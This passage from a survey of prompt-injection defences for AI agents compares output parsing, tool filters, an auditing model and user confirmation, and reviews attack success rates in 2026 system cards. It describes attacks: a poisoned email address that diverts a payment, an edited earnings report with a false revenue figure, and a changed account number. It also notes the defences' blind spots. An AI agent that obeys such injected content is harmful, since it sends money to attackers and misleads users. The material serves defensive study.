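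Some tasks need a long passage, such as an email to summarise, and a strict format cannot keep an injection out of it. For these tasks, Yu and colleagues added a second check, which shows the text to the model and detects whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, the model removes the words that triggered the call.

The table compares the two steps, used together, with a tool filter, an existing defence that selects in advance the tools a task needs and withholds the others. Attack success figures are for the strongest of three static attacks on AgentDojo.

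| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, tool filter | Tasks completed, parsing and check | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, tool filter | Attack success, parsing and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 65% | 48% | 26.4% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 44% | 29% | 22.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 72% | 45% | 29.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

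Parsing and checking together stopped almost every attack, but Qwen then failed nearly half the tasks it could otherwise complete. Much of that loss came from the second check, which sometimes removed ordinary data. With parsing alone, Qwen completed 64% of tasks. Letting the parser read the full conversation raised that to 72% but lowered Llama's completion rate from 38% to 26%. Parsing alone was less secure than the combination, and the strongest attack still succeeded 4.5% of the time on gpt-oss-120b.

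The tool filter may suit some operators better. It let through more attacks but interfered far less with useful work, and it limits the agent's sinks directly. The study didn't test either defence against an adaptive attacker. This omission matters more for parsing, because the parser is a language model that reads the attacker's text.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge an attack their method would miss. A user asks the agent to pay "Doctor John", and the agent looks up the doctor's email address in material that an attacker has changed. The false address has a valid format, and the payment tool is the right one, so the parser passes the address on and the money goes to the attacker. As with the altered invoice, strict formats don't solve this problem.

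*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second model to audit each tool call without seeing the raw outside material. This model receives the user's request, the proposed call and a brief record of earlier steps. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user or earlier steps specified. If a call fails the audit, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to correct it.

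AgentVisor reduced attack success to 0.65%, with an average loss of 1.45% in useful work. That loss is much smaller than CaMeL's or parsing's, but the tests used only hand-written attacks. The software also runs the corrected call without auditing it again. The auditor can compare a recipient only with information it already has, so it has no basis for rejecting Doctor John's false address if the user never gave the true one.

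### When the answer itself is the target

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a company's earnings report, and the agent finds a copy that an attacker has edited. In a new passage written in the style of the report, the attacker claims that revenue rose by 12%, when it fell by 3%. The agent includes the false figure in its summary.

In this example, the agent's job includes both fetching a page and writing a reply. Safe Url blocks nothing, because no private information leaves the conversation. CaMeL's plan is to fetch the report, have the quarantined model summarise it and show the result. The plan runs as intended, and the interpreter's labels correctly show that the summary came from that page. A parser that extracts revenue growth would find a valid percentage. AgentVisor receives a request to fetch an earnings report, which is what the user wanted.

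These defences limit what the agent does, but the attacker in this case wants to change what the user believes. Pai's camouflaged injections and the hotel listing in AgentDojo were also meant to do this. A company that relies on restricting actions therefore has only its detectors and the model's judgement to stop this kind of attack.

Source labels could still help if the software showed them to the user. If a summary's label showed that the revenue figure came from an unofficial copy, a careful reader would have a reason to check the company's own filing. Software could also compare the figure with a second source that the attacker can't edit. This works for figures and names, but a misleading judgement about a company's prospects is much harder to check this way.

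The false figure may also reach a sink later. If a second agent trades shares based on the summary, an answer that looked harmless causes a financial loss. Multi-CaMeL's labels stay attached when data passes between agents, so a policy could require confirmation before any trade that depends on an unverified page. The labels can't track the information once a person has read the summary and decides to trade on it.

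### Asking the user

Software that can't tell whether an action is legitimate usually asks the user to confirm it. OpenAI often has its agents ask before they send an email or complete a purchase. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) also describes Watch mode, which requires the user to explicitly approve sensitive actions such as sending messages and making payments.

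Asking a user for approval only catches errors the user can recognise. If the agent asks permission to pay a familiar supplier the expected amount, most users will approve, even though the attacker has changed the account number. To catch this, they would have to find the correct number somewhere else, which is much of the work they hoped to delegate. In the earnings example, the agent takes no action that would lead it to ask for approval.

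Frequent requests also make people careless. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times a day, and one request a year results from an attack. The user will approve about 7,300 requests a year, nearly all of them correctly, and has little reason to examine the malicious one closely. Asking less often helps, but only if the software can identify which actions need approval.

The agent's own description of an action is poor evidence, since a hijacked agent may leave out the attacker's task. It is safer for ordinary software to show the actual recipient, amount and data in the approval request. Safe Url does something similar when it shows the user the information that would leave the conversation.

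Users can also reduce the number of dangerous actions available to an agent. OpenAI recommends giving narrow instructions instead of telling an agent to read all email and do whatever is needed. It also suggests using Atlas in logged-out mode for tasks that don't require an account, so that a hijacked agent can't access the user's accounts. These precautions work even if the user never notices an attack, but they make the agent less convenient.

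### What the 2026 system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's cards report how often attacks succeeded with and without additional safeguards, although the settings and attackers differ between models. The table begins with an older test of Anthropic's Chrome extension for comparison.

| Model and setting | How success is counted | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
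|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Chrome extension | Share of all attacks | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, extended thinking | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser, extended thinking | Each attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

In the first test, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. An earlier set of safeguards had barely helped, with an attack success rate of 7.6%, so the results also show how much the effectiveness of two sets of safeguards can differ on the same model.

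The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's report on the card released in February 2026. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 86% of the time, yet the success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%. Some situations were evidently much harder to attack than others, which limited the benefit of repeated attempts. The setting mattered even more, since the same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, also without safeguards.

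VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers the Opus 4.8 card from May. With safeguards on and extended thinking off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5 were tested differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable. On the later test, the rate before safeguards fell from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

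An attack that succeeds 0.5% of the time is unlikely to affect any one user but may still be worthwhile for an attacker who reaches many. If 10,000 agents each read a hostile page once, with a 0.5% chance of obeying it, about 50 will obey.

Anthropic reports that the next model, Claude Opus 5, made its largest agent safety gains in resisting injections in coding, computer use and browsing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The true success rate in similar scenarios could still be about 2%. In a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

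Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. Anthropic ran its agent safety tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, and its system card also has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

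The comparisons with and without safeguards test all the safeguards together, so they don't show how many attacks Anthropic's activation probes caught or how often the probes interrupted harmless work. A buyer would need both figures to judge the probes.

OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 is harder to compare. VentureBeat reports that the card covered injections in a single section, on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services. The card also gives a robustness score, where higher is better, instead of an attack success rate. OpenAI does use adaptive attackers internally. Nolan describes one, trained by reinforcement learning to attack Atlas, that found strategies OpenAI's human testers had missed. OpenAI still told users in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".
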